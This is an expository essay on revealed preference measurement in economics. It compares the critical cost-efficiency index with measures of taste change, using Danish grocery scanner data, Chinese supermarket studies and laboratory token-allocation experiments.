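The economist describes each function by its values and slopes at the bundles in the record. A slope lists how much utility one more unit of each good would add. Linear inequalities ensure that the function for purchase k is well behaved and makes that purchase optimal. The economist then minimises the sum of two kinds of distance:

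- the distance between the utility values that each pair of functions gives to the observed bundles;
- the distance between the slope of each function at each bundle and the slope that would make that bundle optimal at the prices the consumer paid for it.

This is a convex program, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at an inferior one. The total distance is zero exactly when one utility function can explain the whole record.

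For the fruit shopper, suppose again that an extra euro is worth one unit of utility on both days. Considering only the two bundles, the closest functions are 2a + b on Monday and a + 2b on Friday. With straight-line distances, the total is about 8.5. But if we measure fruit in grams instead of kilos, the slopes become a thousand times smaller and the total falls to about 5.7, although the shopper's preferences are the same. An economist would have to fix the units of every good, as well as the scale of utility, before comparing two people's totals.

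In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed an approach that does not require a measure of distance. They find the fewest preference rankings needed to make each of a person's choices the best available option under at least one ranking. For a record of purchases, this is the smallest number of groups an economist can divide the purchases into so that each group satisfies GARP.

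Explaining the choices of Alice, Bob or the fruit shopper takes two preference rankings, even though Alice used her second ranking for only one of ten purchases and Bob used his for five. The number of rankings doesn't depend on units, but it doesn't show how often someone uses each ranking or how different the rankings are.

### Are preferences really needed?

With these methods, an economist can measure preference change without knowing anyone's preferences, contrary to what Crawford and Pless suggest. The smallest taste shift, the smallest distance between utility functions and the smallest number of rankings can all be calculated from prices and quantities. Like the CCEI, each is a minimum, so the true change may be larger.

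Crawford and Pless are right that inefficiency is easier to express. A CCEI of 0.8 is a share of spending, whatever the person buys. To quantify a change in preferences, an economist first has to choose a measure, and different measures can rank the same people differently. Willingness to pay is in euros, but it applies to a particular good, so we cannot easily say whether a fall of 1 euro per kilo of apples is a larger change than a fall of 2 euros per packet of cigarettes.

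Neither kind of measurement shows which explanation is correct. For a single consumer, the smallest taste shift is zero exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP, so violations that Adams and colleagues would attribute to changing tastes could instead be attributed to inefficiency. Their result depends on assuming that smokers chose efficiently, just as the fruit shopper's 20% waste depends on assuming that tastes stayed the same.

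### The objection to explaining behaviour by tastes

Some economists would reject the preference-change explanation even if it were easy to measure. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe a traditional view on which economists may criticise a person "for inefficiency in satisfying his desires, but the desires themselves are data". On that view, once an economist traces behaviour to a change in tastes, they have nothing more to say about it. Stigler and Becker prefer to treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, so an economist has to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes to explain behaviour.

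They admit that this assumption cannot be proved directly, and ask economists to judge it by how useful its explanations are. They object that changing tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom". The theorem of Adams and colleagues supports this objection, since a changing taste for just one good can explain almost any record.

Stigler and Becker argue instead that people use goods, time and knowledge to produce the things they really want, such as good health or what the paper calls "euphoria". In harmful addiction, they argue, past use of a drug makes euphoria more costly to produce. If demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to this cost, the user takes more and more of the drug while getting less euphoria, even though their tastes have not changed. The theory also predicts that a cigarette tax would do little to reduce smoking among addicts.

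New information can also change people's choices without changing their preferences. Someone who doesn't know that berries contain vitamin C will not eat them to prevent scurvy. Learning this changes what they expect berries to do, but not how much they want to avoid scurvy. Likewise, a smoker who learns that smoking can cause heart disease may want pleasure and health as much as before, but now expects cigarettes to provide less of what they want. In Stigler and Becker's terms, the "shadow price" of what the smoker gets from cigarettes has risen.

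This closely resembles the virtual price in the tobacco study. Stable tastes with a rising hidden price can lead to the same purchases as a stable base utility function with a falling taste for tobacco. Burton and Young (1990), in *Changes in Consumer Preferences for Meat in Great Britain*, quote Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer's remark that, when the hidden variables cannot be observed, there may be "little cutting edge to the distinction between preferences and constraints".

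Hidden prices can also be adjusted to fit the data as freely as hidden tastes, unless someone measures them separately. The surveys about heart disease partly do this, because they measure what people believed independently of what they bought. As with the mealy apple, smokers whose deeper tastes stayed the same need not have wasted any money.

According to Echenique, Landsburg (1981) used revealed preference theory in *Taste Change in the United Kingdom, 1900-1955* to argue that British consumers' preferences did not change over those years. The result is weaker evidence of stable tastes if incomes grew enough to keep the budgets from overlapping.

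Burton and Young's study of meat suggests that a revealed preference test can miss a change in tastes. They examined British purchases of beef, lamb, pork, chicken and fish in 112 quarters from 1960 to 1987. Purchases directly contradicted each other in only 6 of the 6,216 pairs of quarters. These contradictions were so small that they would count as evidence against stable preferences only if the data were accurate to within about a third of one per cent. But the demand equations Burton and Young estimated from the same data fitted significantly better when they allowed tastes to drift over time. The drift might represent concern about health, or anything else that changed slowly over those years, such as the spread of home freezers.

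## Danish households and the cost of everyday shopping

The tobacco study assumed that smokers chose efficiently and measured how much their tastes had changed. Crawford and Pless instead assume that each Danish household's preferences stayed the same throughout 2015, and they attribute every inconsistency in its purchases to inefficiency. The 1,664 households in their study have an average CCEI of 0.5084. Crawford and Pless conclude that poor decisions cost these households about half of their day-to-day consumption budget. They also conclude that people who feel stressed or worry about money choose slightly better than others.

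If that is right, households could raise their living standards considerably by shopping better. But what a household wants to buy also depends on what it still has at home, so changing preferences are a serious alternative explanation.

### From barcodes to a score

The data come from YouGov Shopper Denmark, a consumer panel in which one member of each household scans the barcodes of everything the household buys. After removing errors, Crawford and Pless were left with about 2.1 million purchases of 49,068 products by 2,400 households. They kept the 1,664 households that had also answered questions about their circumstances, self-control, stress and finances. Over the year, these households on average shopped on 129 days, bought 488 different products and spent 181 kroner (about 24 euros) per trip.

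Each shopping day counts as one observation, and the budget is what the household spent that day. Each barcode counts as a separate good, so small and large bottles of the same drink have separate prices.

To compare two days, an economist needs to know what each day's basket would have cost on the other day. A household's records contain prices only for the products it bought. The average trip covered about eight of the 488 products, so 98% of the prices are missing on a typical day.

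Crawford and Pless replace each missing price with one drawn at random from those recorded for the same product, then calculate the household's CCEI. They do this 1,000 times, with new draws each time, and use the average as the household's final score, although they find that fewer than 250 rounds usually give a stable figure.

A stable figure can still be wrong. Suppose coffee costs 3 euros and tea 4 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Friday. A shopper buys the cheaper drink each day, so the purchases are consistent. But nobody buys either drink at 4 euros, so that price is never recorded. Suppose the two missing prices are drawn independently from recorded prices, which are 2 euros half the time and 3 euros the other half. In a quarter of the draws, both missing prices are 2 euros, and the shopper seems to have paid 3 euros each day for one drink when the other cost 2. The score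 is two thirds in those draws and 1 in the rest, so the average is about 0.92. More draws would make this average more precise but no closer to the true score of 1.

Random prices can also be too high and hide a real conflict. But the two kinds of error are unlikely to cancel out, because the score depends on the worst conflict in the record. With thousands of pairs of days, one severe false conflict is enough to lower the score, while hiding a real conflict often leaves another that is nearly as bad. The procedure also treats every product as available on every shopping day, even if the shop the household visited did not stock it.

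### Why earlier studies found 0.97 and 0.99

Earlier researchers using supermarket data found much higher scores. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied 494 households that shopped at four stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the violations were mostly small. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, studied 977 households in Denver over 24 months. Crawford and Pless give the average efficiency as 0.97 for the first study and 0.99 for the 2016 version of the second.

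They offer three explanations for the gap. They consider the most important to be that they have about five times as many observations per household. The American researchers combined purchases into 26 or 24 periods of about a month, largely to avoid missing prices. Each new observation can add conflicts but cannot remove any, so the score can only fall or stay the same. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of observations. There are 325 pairs among 26 months and 8,256 among 129 days.

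Chen, Liu and colleagues studied 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers, and their results show how strong this effect can be. Every row of the table covers the same shoppers and the same two goods, meat and vegetables.

| Purchases included | Pairs of months | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| One season over two years (6 months) | 15 | 0.995 to 0.996 |
| One year (12 months) | 66 | 0.978 and 0.986 |
| Both years (24 months) | 276 | 0.946 |

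Nobody became worse at shopping between the first row and the last. The table does not show what the score would be over 129 days, but a large fall would not be surprising.

Crawford and Pless also point out that their study covers a much wider range of goods. Households might be consistent within a few food categories but inconsistent across everything they buy. The wider range can't be the whole explanation, because Chen, Liu and colleagues used only two categories and still found a lower average than the American studies.

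The remaining explanation is that the American researchers grouped products into categories and removed some price variation. Dean and Martin assumed that all households faced the same prices, and Echenique and colleagues left out discounts because they could not observe them fully. Crawford and Pless suspect that this hid real inefficiency. The Chinese results partly support this, since those researchers calculated a separate price for each household and found lower scores.

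But combining products can create conflicts as well as hide them, as Dean and Martin acknowledge. In the Chinese study, a household's price of meat is the total shelf price of the meat it bought divided by the number of kilos. A household that buys steak instead of mince for a family celebration therefore raises its own price of meat. If it also buys more meat that month, then, like the fruit shopper, it appears to want more because the price is higher.

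Crawford and Pless write that, whatever the reasons, their consumers are far less efficient than those in earlier studies. That conclusion does not follow if, as they believe, most of the gap comes from the number of observations. The Danish and American households might be equally careful, and the gap might arise only because the daily records contain more chances to find a conflict. One could check by recalculating the score from 24 randomly chosen shopping days for each Danish household, but Crawford and Pless do not report this.

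Dean and Martin calculated which comparisons they would have to ignore to make each household's choices consistent, weighting each comparison by the money involved and looking for the smallest total. This total was only 0.16% of the average household's spending, but it was also low, at 0.45%, for imaginary households that chose at random from the same budgets. Dean and Martin concluded that the real households were only moderately more rational than random choice.

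Chen, Liu and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They kept each shopper's budgets and prices but shuffled the shares spent on meat and vegetables across months. Only 23% of shoppers scored higher than at least 95% of their own shuffled records. Crawford and Pless make no such comparison, so we do not know how random shopping would score on the Danish daily data.

### Did the households waste half their budget?

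A CCEI of about 0.51 means that, if preferences were stable, the household could have reached the same utility for roughly half the money on at least one purchase. If the household shopped only once a year, this would nearly mean that it wasted half its budget, but with 129 trips, the index gives almost no information about the other 128.

In most cases, a single pair of days determines a household's score for the whole year. This follows from a calculation Crawford and Pless made to find out how often transitivity matters, that is, how often a chain of three or more purchases produces a worse conflict than any two purchases do directly. For each draw of the missing prices, they compared the usual score with one that counts only direct conflicts between two days. The scores differed in 7.7% of draws on average. In the other 92%, the worst pair of days was enough to produce the score.

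If two days give a household a score of 0.5, then on each day the other day's basket would have cost no more than half of what the household spent. If the two trips cost the same, each basket must have been available for half price or less on the other day. If they cost different amounts, this must still be true of at least one basket. It is quite ordinary for one packet of coffee to cost half as much on another day, but it would be remarkable for a trolley of forty groceries, because price rises and price cuts partly cancel out. The conflicts that determine the scores may therefore often involve very small trips, though Crawford and Pless don't report which trips they were.

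The CCEI does not weight trips by how much the household spent. Suppose a household makes 127 consistent trips at 181 kroner each. On two more trips it buys a single item, a different one each time, and pays 20 kroner when the other item would have cost 10. Its score for the year is 0.5, even though under some stable rankings it wasted only 10 of the roughly 23,000 kroner it spent, or 0.04%.

The real Danish households may have wasted much more than that. Some may even have wasted half their budgets, since a low score is compatible with large losses on every trip. But the average of 0.5084 doesn't support the claim about half of the consumption budget, which would require a measure that adds up losses over the year.

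The American households' inconsistencies look less severe when measured in total money. Echenique and colleagues found that a trader exploiting a typical conflict could extract about 6% of a household's food spending, or 12.80 dollars at the average monthly food bill of 213 dollars. Kader also included longer cycles of purchases in the average and obtained similar figures from the same data. These averages cover only the purchases that conflict, so they too overstate the loss as a share of everything the household spent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, defend the amount a trader could extract as a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from utility maximisation. The CCEI is easier to compute but does not measure total waste.

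### Towels on Monday, soap on Friday

The calculations so far assume stable preferences. Crawford and Pless believe their model already allows for a household that needs towels one day and soap another, because the household can aim for a different level of utility each time.

This is true if prices stay the same. Suppose the household buys a pack of towels on Monday and a bar of soap on Friday, and that towels cost 2 euros a pack and soap 1 euro a bar on both days. Monday's purchase reveals that the household prefers towels to soap. Friday's purchase doesn't contradict this, because towels would have cost more than the household spent that day, and it settled for something cheaper that it valued less.

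Now let the prices swap between the two days.

| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (towels, soap) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Bundle bought | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cost of that bundle | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the other day's bundle | 1 | 1 |

These purchases violate GARP whatever levels of utility the household was aiming for, and the CCEI is 0.5, almost exactly the Danish average.

The household may have run out of towels on Monday and soap on Friday. If so, buying soap on Monday would have saved a euro but left the household without towels. Such changes in need are a form of preference change, because the household ranks the same two purchases differently on the two days. Its deeper preferences can still be stable, since it may always want one pack of towels and one bar of soap in the house and buy whichever is missing.

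Crawford and Pless assume that preferences are "intertemporally separable", meaning that what someone bought yesterday doesn't affect how they rank today's options. They say their model fits any theory with this property. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for restaurant meals but fails for soap, since a household that bought six bars yesterday has little use for another today. Scanner data make the problem worse because they record when a household buys something, which can be weeks before anyone uses it.

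Cost-rationalizability does not require people to buy things when they are cheapest. A very organised household could have saved money by buying Friday's soap on Monday, when it was cheap. But it would be odd to count a household as inefficient for not doing this while excusing it for buying its Thanksgiving turkey when prices are high.

It takes few trips of this kind to produce a score of 0.5. Suppose a household sometimes goes out to replace one product that has run out, a different product each time, and always pays the regular price of 20 kroner. On any given day, each of the other products has a one in five chance of being on offer at 10 kroner. Two trips conflict if each product was on offer on the day the household bought the other one. The chance of this is 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%, for any pair of trips.

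| Trips for a single product | Pairs of trips | Chance that at least one pair brings the score down to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 10 | 45 | 84% |
| 20 | 190 | more than 99.9% |

A household that made twenty such trips in a year would almost certainly score 0.5 or lower, even if it bought exactly what it needed every time. A year of sensible shopping could therefore produce a score like those of the Danish households. Real shopping is more complicated, though, and the example does not show that these households were efficient.

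This also changes how we should interpret monthly data. Suppose a household buys towels for 2 euros in one week of the month and soap for 2 euros in another, as in the table of prices above, and does the same the following month. In monthly data it buys one of each at prices of (2, 2) in both months, so its purchases are consistent and its score is 1, whereas in daily data its score is 0.5. Crawford and Pless argue that monthly data average out real inefficiencies. But if the household was buying what it had run out of, monthly data average out changes in its needs instead.

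Monthly data are poorly suited to detecting changes in preferences that occur as a household uses up and restocks its food within a few weeks. Echenique and colleagues checked whether choices of foods with seasonal demand conflicted more severely between peak and off-peak seasons. They found no evidence of this and concluded that stable preferences without a seasonal component could describe their data. This is some evidence against seasonal changes in preferences, but it has little bearing on the shorter-term changes.

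### Stress, worry and the score

Crawford and Pless find that measured inefficiency is related to how people feel. They argue that this relationship would not exist if their scores were an artefact of daily data and had nothing to do with the people themselves. They take it as a sign that economic theory captures "something real and meaningful about human behavior".

The questionnaires contained 56 statements about topics such as stress, self-control and money. Crawford and Pless combined them into seven components and examined how each related to the score, controlling for age, income, education, employment and household type. Two components had a statistically significant relationship with the score. One measures stress and anxiety, and the other measures financial concerns, such as having too much debt or wanting better control of spending.

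| | Stress and anxiety | Financial concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in CCEI per point, without controls | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Difference in CCEI per point, with controls | 0.017 | 0.017 |

On the usual scaling, one point is one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average household and one more stressed than five out of six households. A household that much more stressed scores about 0.526 instead of 0.509. Background characteristics alone explain 9.2% of the variation in scores, and adding all seven psychological components raises this to 10.2%.

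Crawford and Pless say that people's emotional state matters as much as their material circumstances. This is defensible if material circumstances means income, which has no significant relationship with the score once the analysis includes financial worry. It is less convincing for circumstances in general, because in another of their analyses, which selects the most useful predictors, age and household composition account for about a third of the explained variation, while stress and financial concerns together account for less than a fifth.

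The direction of the effect is surprising. Crawford and Pless contrast it with the finding of Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) that relieving financial worries made manufacturing workers more productive. They suggest that worry distracts people at work but makes them pay more attention to prices when they shop. This is plausible, though their study shows only a correlation.

A correlation with stress shows that the scores are not pure noise, but scores could be related to stress without measuring inefficiency. The most obvious possible reason is the number of shopping days, which varies widely between households, since more days can only lower the score. If worried people shop less often, or buy fewer different products, they will tend to score higher even if their decisions are no better. The same would happen if stressed people forgot to scan some of their shopping.

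Crawford and Pless considered controlling for the number of shopping days and products but left these controls out of the reported results. They argue that both numbers depend on household characteristics, some of them unobserved, so controlling for the numbers could distort the results. They say the controls made little difference to the overall findings but give no figures. Their statistical concern is legitimate, but readers need the figures to rule out the possibility that worry raises the score only by reducing the number of trips, without improving anyone's choices.

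The Chinese supermarket data give little support to the view that the score reflects a lasting ability. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared 938 shoppers' scores in two years with their scores in two other years. The rank correlations were between 0.11 and 0.19, where 1 would mean that the shoppers ranked in exactly the same order both times. Scores for different kinds of food were just as weakly related. The correlations rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about preferences, so some part of how people shop may be persistent but mostly fail to show up in the ordinary CCEI.

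These researchers also found no relationship between supermarket scores and neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to feel anxious. This is only an indirect check on the Danish result, since neuroticism differs from current stress and the Chinese scores come from monthly data. But if anxiety generally made people more efficient shoppers, we might expect to see some relationship.

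Even if the Danish relationship is real and has nothing to do with the number of trips, changing needs could explain it. Planning shopping for more than one day at a time is one of the strongest predictors of a high score. Planners may score higher because they make better choices (the inefficiency explanation) or because they run out of things less often, so their needs vary less from trip to trip (the preference-change explanation).

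Financial worry can also be interpreted in both ways. Conflicts arise when people buy more of what is expensive at the time. A household that is short of money may buy whichever brand is discounted, and will rarely produce such conflicts even if its tastes vary. A household with more money may buy the brand it feels like that day and score much lower. The score would then reflect a real difference in how much prices affect the two households' choices, but the second household need not have wasted anything by its own standards.

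The dates in the scanner data could help separate the two explanations. If changing needs explain the conflicts, they should be concentrated in goods that can be stored, and often involve a product the household passed up because it had bought some recently. If households are careless about prices, the time since the last purchase should matter much less. Crawford and Pless have the barcodes and dates for this test, but they treat each day's preferences as independent of what the household bought before.

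## Laboratory budgets and explanations beyond the two

Many of the problems with grocery records disappear in a laboratory. The experimenter sets the budget and knows every price, including the prices of options the subject doesn't choose. Subjects usually divide money or tokens, so running out of a product at home doesn't affect their choices. Rounds are seconds or minutes apart, which leaves little time for a lasting change in taste. Brief changes are still possible, since a subject may feel bolder in one round than in the next or lose interest halfway through.

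### Tokens in two accounts

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from an internet panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, subjects divided tokens between a blue account and a red account by clicking a point on a straight line on a graph. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and then one of the two accounts, with equal chances. The subject received 25 cents for each token in that account. The two goods are therefore money if the blue account is picked and money if the red account is picked.

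The fruit shopper's choices can be restated in tokens by multiplying the quantities by ten. In one round the line runs from 50 blue tokens to 100 red ones, so a blue token costs twice as much as a red one, and the subject takes 40 blue and 20 red. In a later round the line runs from 100 blue to 50 red, and the subject takes 20 blue and 40 red. The CCEI is again 0.8.

The Dutch subjects' average CCEI was 0.881. Low-income subjects scored 3.3 percentage points lower than high-income ones, and older subjects scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced twice as many rounds.

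In this task we can sometimes recognise a mistake from a single choice, which was impossible with fruit. A subject who chooses 40 blue and 20 red tokens has an even chance of receiving 40 or 20, because the two accounts are equally likely to pay. The same budget line offered 20 blue and 60 red, an even chance of 20 or 60. Anyone who wants more tokens should prefer the second option, however cautious they are, so a change in the subject's attitude to risk cannot explain the choice. A sudden hunch that blue would come up could explain it, but the subject would have to ignore the equal odds.

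Choi and colleagues look for such choices by adding a mirror image of every round, with blue and red swapped, as if the subject had made that choice too. The mirror image of 40 blue and 20 red matches the fruit shopper's other purchase, so a single round can produce a score of 0.8. With the mirror images included, the average score falls from 0.881 to 0.733. The method also detects subjects who always put everything into the same account. Their choices satisfy GARP, even though they often buy the more expensive tokens for no reason.

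But choices can violate GARP even when each one is reasonable on its own. Suppose the budget line first runs from 100 blue tokens to 50 red, and the subject takes 40 blue and 30 red. Later it runs from 80 blue to 64 red, and the subject takes 70 blue and 8 red. Blue tokens are cheaper both times, and both choices favour blue. But each time the other bundle would have cost less, so together the two choices violate GARP. A cautious person might well make the first choice and a bold person the second, so a brief change in the subject's willingness to take risks explains the two choices as well as a mistake does.

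### Consistency and wealth

Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth, which they chose because it results from many decisions in different settings. Their main analysis covers 517 households and uses the score of the person who manages the household's finances. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 18% more wealth. Other versions gave figures between 15% and 19%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that people also use outside the laboratory.

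They considered whether differences in preferences could account for the link with wealth. The link barely changed when they controlled for subjects' risk tolerance and conscientiousness. But these controls describe a person's average preferences, while on the preference-change explanation, scores depend on how much those preferences vary from round to round. Someone whose risk tolerance fluctuates might also sell shares in a panic and end up poorer.

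The link with wealth is good evidence that the scores relate to something that matters outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that this is skill in pursuing stable preferences. Choi and colleagues themselves list three possible causes of GARP violations: slips, simple rules people adopt because the best choice is hard to work out, and an unobserved factor that changes preferences between choices.

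### Do the scores repeat?

If consistency is a lasting ability, people who score well once should tend to score well again. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking people to divide hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the standard they adopted, a value below 0.5 is poor and one between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate.

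In their main study, 148 people completed two sets of 40 rounds in each of three formats. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the format. About five months later, 97 of these people repeated the task in one format, and reliability across the two dates was 0.51. Nitsch and colleagues also split Choi and colleagues' data into two halves and found a reliability of 0.50. (Each half contained only about 12 rounds, so the full 25-round score is probably somewhat more reliable.)

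So perhaps half of the variation between people's scores is lasting. The rest does not undermine the link with wealth, since random variation in a score usually makes such a link look weaker than it is, but it makes a single score a poor guide to the person. In Nitsch and colleagues' data, the group's average score predicted a person's next score better than that person's own previous score did. They tentatively attribute this more to small differences between people, most of whom were fairly consistent, than to large measurement errors.

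Shopping data give less support to the idea of a general ability to choose consistently. Chen, Liu and colleagues invited the 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers whose grocery records they had studied to take part in a 22-round version of the token task. The customers' average score in the experiment was 0.941, but their laboratory and supermarket scores were uncorrelated on all four consistency indices the researchers used.

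Supermarket scores barely repeat from one period to another, so a low correlation with laboratory scores is partly to be expected. If laboratory scores have a reliability of about 0.5 and supermarket scores about 0.15, they would correlate at only about 0.27 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.15) even if both measured the same ability. But a correlation of that size would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,055 people, so it seems more likely that the two scores measure largely different things.

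Scores on different laboratory tasks are somewhat correlated. Another 302 customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. This may be partly because people handle similar screens in similar ways. Of those who tended to pick options near the middle in the risk task, 45% did the same when sharing with a stranger, compared with 20% of everyone else. A simple rule like this can produce very consistent choices, so a high score does not prove that someone worked out what they wanted.

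Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that more neurotic people scored slightly lower in the experiment, whereas stressed and anxious people scored slightly higher in the Danish grocery data. This contrast is another, though indirect, reason to doubt that both kinds of score reflect the same ability.

### Bundles too similar to tell apart

Some economists have proposed more specific mechanisms for GARP violations. In one, a person has stable preferences but cannot perceive small differences between bundles. Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, borrows this idea from the psychology of perception. According to the Weber-Fechner law, people can tell two weights or two sounds apart only if they differ by a certain proportion.

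Dziewulski applies the same idea to bundles. A consumer has a noticeable difference of λ if they can always tell that one bundle is better than another when it contains at least λ times as much of every good. The consumer picks a bundle they can afford and doesn't noticeably prefer any other affordable bundle to it. The smallest λ that accounts for a record of choices is 1 divided by the CCEI.

For the fruit shopper, λ is 1/0.8 = 1.25. On Monday the shopper bought (4, 2) for 10 euros. The same money could have bought (2.5, 5), which contains 25% more of both fruits than (2, 4). If the shopper likes (4, 2) and (2, 4) equally, they passed up a bundle 25% better than the one they bought. A shopper who doesn't notice differences until they are just over 25% could easily make this choice.

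This is a form of the inefficiency explanation that also gives a cause for the inefficiency. Dziewulski has to assume that the consumer's underlying ranking stays the same across all choices, because otherwise changing preferences could account for the violations. The cause may also make the loss seem less serious, since a shopper who misses the better of two baskets of fruit could not perceive the difference between them. Small losses can still add up, though. With a threshold of 25%, the shopper doesn't notice any single cut of a tenth, but after three such cuts the basket is noticeably worse than the original.

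### Misread prices and misjudged tastes

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, start from the condition for a best choice. The marginal rate of substitution is the quantity of bananas a shopper would give up for a little more apple, per unit of apple. At the best bundle it equals the price of apples divided by the price of bananas. De Clippel and Rozen allow the two to differ, as long as

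1 − ε ≤ (marginal rate of substitution) / (price ratio) ≤ 1/(1 − ε).

Their index is the smallest ε at which one well-behaved utility function, with the usual preference for mixed bundles, can account for all the choices.

On Monday, apples cost twice as much as bananas. The shopper's two purchases fit one ranking only if the shopper acted as if apples were cheaper than bananas on Monday, or more expensive than bananas on Friday. Either way, the price ratio they acted on was wrong by at least a factor of two, so the index is 0.5. De Clippel and Rozen prove that their index is never smaller than 1 minus the CCEI, a difference of 0.2 for this shopper.

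As with the virtual prices in the tobacco study, a misread price and a changed taste have the same effect on the inequalities, and de Clippel and Rozen intend their index to cover both. They also mention coupons missing from the data, the ripeness of fruit, and persuasive salespeople, any of which could explain Monday's purchase.

| What happened on Monday | Was the recorded price right? | Did the shopper waste money? |
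|---|---|---|
| The shopper misread the price of apples | Yes | Yes |
| A coupon cut the price of apples by more than half | No | No |
| The apples were unusually good that day | Yes | No |
| A salesperson talked the shopper into more apples | Yes | Probably, if the shopper regretted it |

The index is the same in every row, so we cannot use it to tell whether the shopper needs help. When de Clippel and Rozen applied the index and the CCEI to Choi and colleagues' data, the two measures differed on which subject was more rational in 15% of all pairs.

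### Errors in the record

Economists usually test GARP as if they knew exactly what each person faced and intended to choose. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, instead test whether errors could have made people who maximise utility look inconsistent. Their only assumption about how the errors are distributed is that they average to zero across people in each round.

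Aguiar and Kashaev applied the test to an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people divided tokens among three accounts. An ordinary GARP test rejects utility maximisation for most of these subjects. Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject it for the group when they allowed for misperceived prices. They strongly rejected it when they allowed only for a trembling hand, meaning that subjects clicked slightly away from where they intended.

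The second result is useful because it shows that the test can reject a theory. The first is less conclusive, because failing to reject a theory doesn't prove it, and individual errors can be large even when they average zero. Aguiar and Kashaev support their assumption that errors average zero with data from Kurtz-David and colleagues, who gave people two tasks that involved no economic choice. In one, people clicked on a marked target on a budget line, and in the other they looked for given coordinates on the line. The average errors were close to zero in both. This supports the assumption, but it does not show that people misread the graphs badly enough to explain the violations.

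For Aguiar and Kashaev, a subject who misreads the graph also counts as maximising utility. Crawford and Pless would call the same behaviour inefficient, because the subject ends up with fewer tokens than they could have had. The two descriptions are compatible, since the subject's preferences and reasoning may be fine even though correcting the misreading would make them better off.

Using a Spanish spending survey and allowing for reporting errors, Aguiar and Kashaev found that the purchases of people living alone fitted a standard model of planning over time, while those of couples did not. They attribute the difference to combining two people's preferences. When partners take turns to shop, their combined purchases can similarly violate GARP even if neither has wasted money or changed their tastes.

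### Consistent choices that break a theory

Economists sometimes reject a theory of choice and call the subjects irrational, when the subjects merely have preferences that the theory excludes. *Ever since Ellsberg* uses a series of scores to distinguish irrationality from such preferences in the same 154 subjects. Each subject made 50 choices among three accounts. The red account had a one-third chance of paying. The blue and green accounts had a combined chance of two thirds, but the subjects didn't know how it was divided between the two accounts.

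Suppose a subject has 100 euros to spend on tokens, and makes these two choices:

| | Blue (odds unknown) | Red (odds one third) | Green (odds unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: price | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 1: tokens | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Round 2: price | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 2: tokens | 10 | 25 | 20 |

In round 1 the subject buys more red than blue, although red costs twice as much. This makes sense only if the subject thinks blue's chance is below one third. In round 2, by the same reasoning, they must think green's chance is below one third. But the two chances must add up to two thirds, so no fixed belief about the odds fits both choices. The choices still satisfy GARP, because each bundle would have cost 120 euros in the other round. The subject may dislike unknown odds, as many people do in Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment.

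*Ever since Ellsberg* first calculates the ordinary CCEI, then the equivalent score for increasingly narrow families of utility functions. The score cannot rise from one step to the next. Functions in the first family treat blue and green alike and respect the known odds, but still allow a dislike of unknown odds. Those in the next family treat all three accounts alike. The last family contains only expected utility, which weights the utility of each possible payoff by its probability.

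| Family of utility functions | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Treats blue and green alike | 68.2% |
| Treats all three accounts alike | 44.8% |
| Expected utility with equal odds | 28.6% |

If a subject scores 0.97 on the ordinary CCEI and 0.75 for expected utility, most of the shortfall comes from the restrictions that expected utility adds to basic consistency. If another subject scores 0.75 on both, the choices are inconsistent even without those restrictions, and attributing them to a dislike of unknown odds would be a mistake. Only 20 of the 154 subjects satisfied GARP perfectly, so researchers who don't check the ordinary CCEI first risk making that mistake often.

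De Clippel and Rozen used their own index in a similar way on Choi and colleagues' data. They found that most of the departure from expected utility came from subjects who did not treat the two equally likely accounts alike. Treating them alike is a much weaker requirement than expected utility, and Choi and colleagues test it with their mirror images.

*Ever since Ellsberg* describes the lower scores as a share of the budget "left on the table". That language fits the ordinary CCEI if preferences are stable, but is misleading for the narrower families. The subject in the example would score below 1 for expected utility but lose nothing as judged by their own preferences. The separate scores also do not show whether the inconsistency comes from inefficiency or from changing preferences.

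### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could offer the same budget several times, sometimes a few seconds apart and sometimes an hour apart. The usual scores would ignore any differences between the choices, because two choices from one budget line cost the same and so don't violate GARP. But if people's choices differ more after an hour than after a few seconds, their tastes are probably drifting. If the choices differ just as much after a few seconds, carelessness is more plausible, although a very brief change of mood would look the same.

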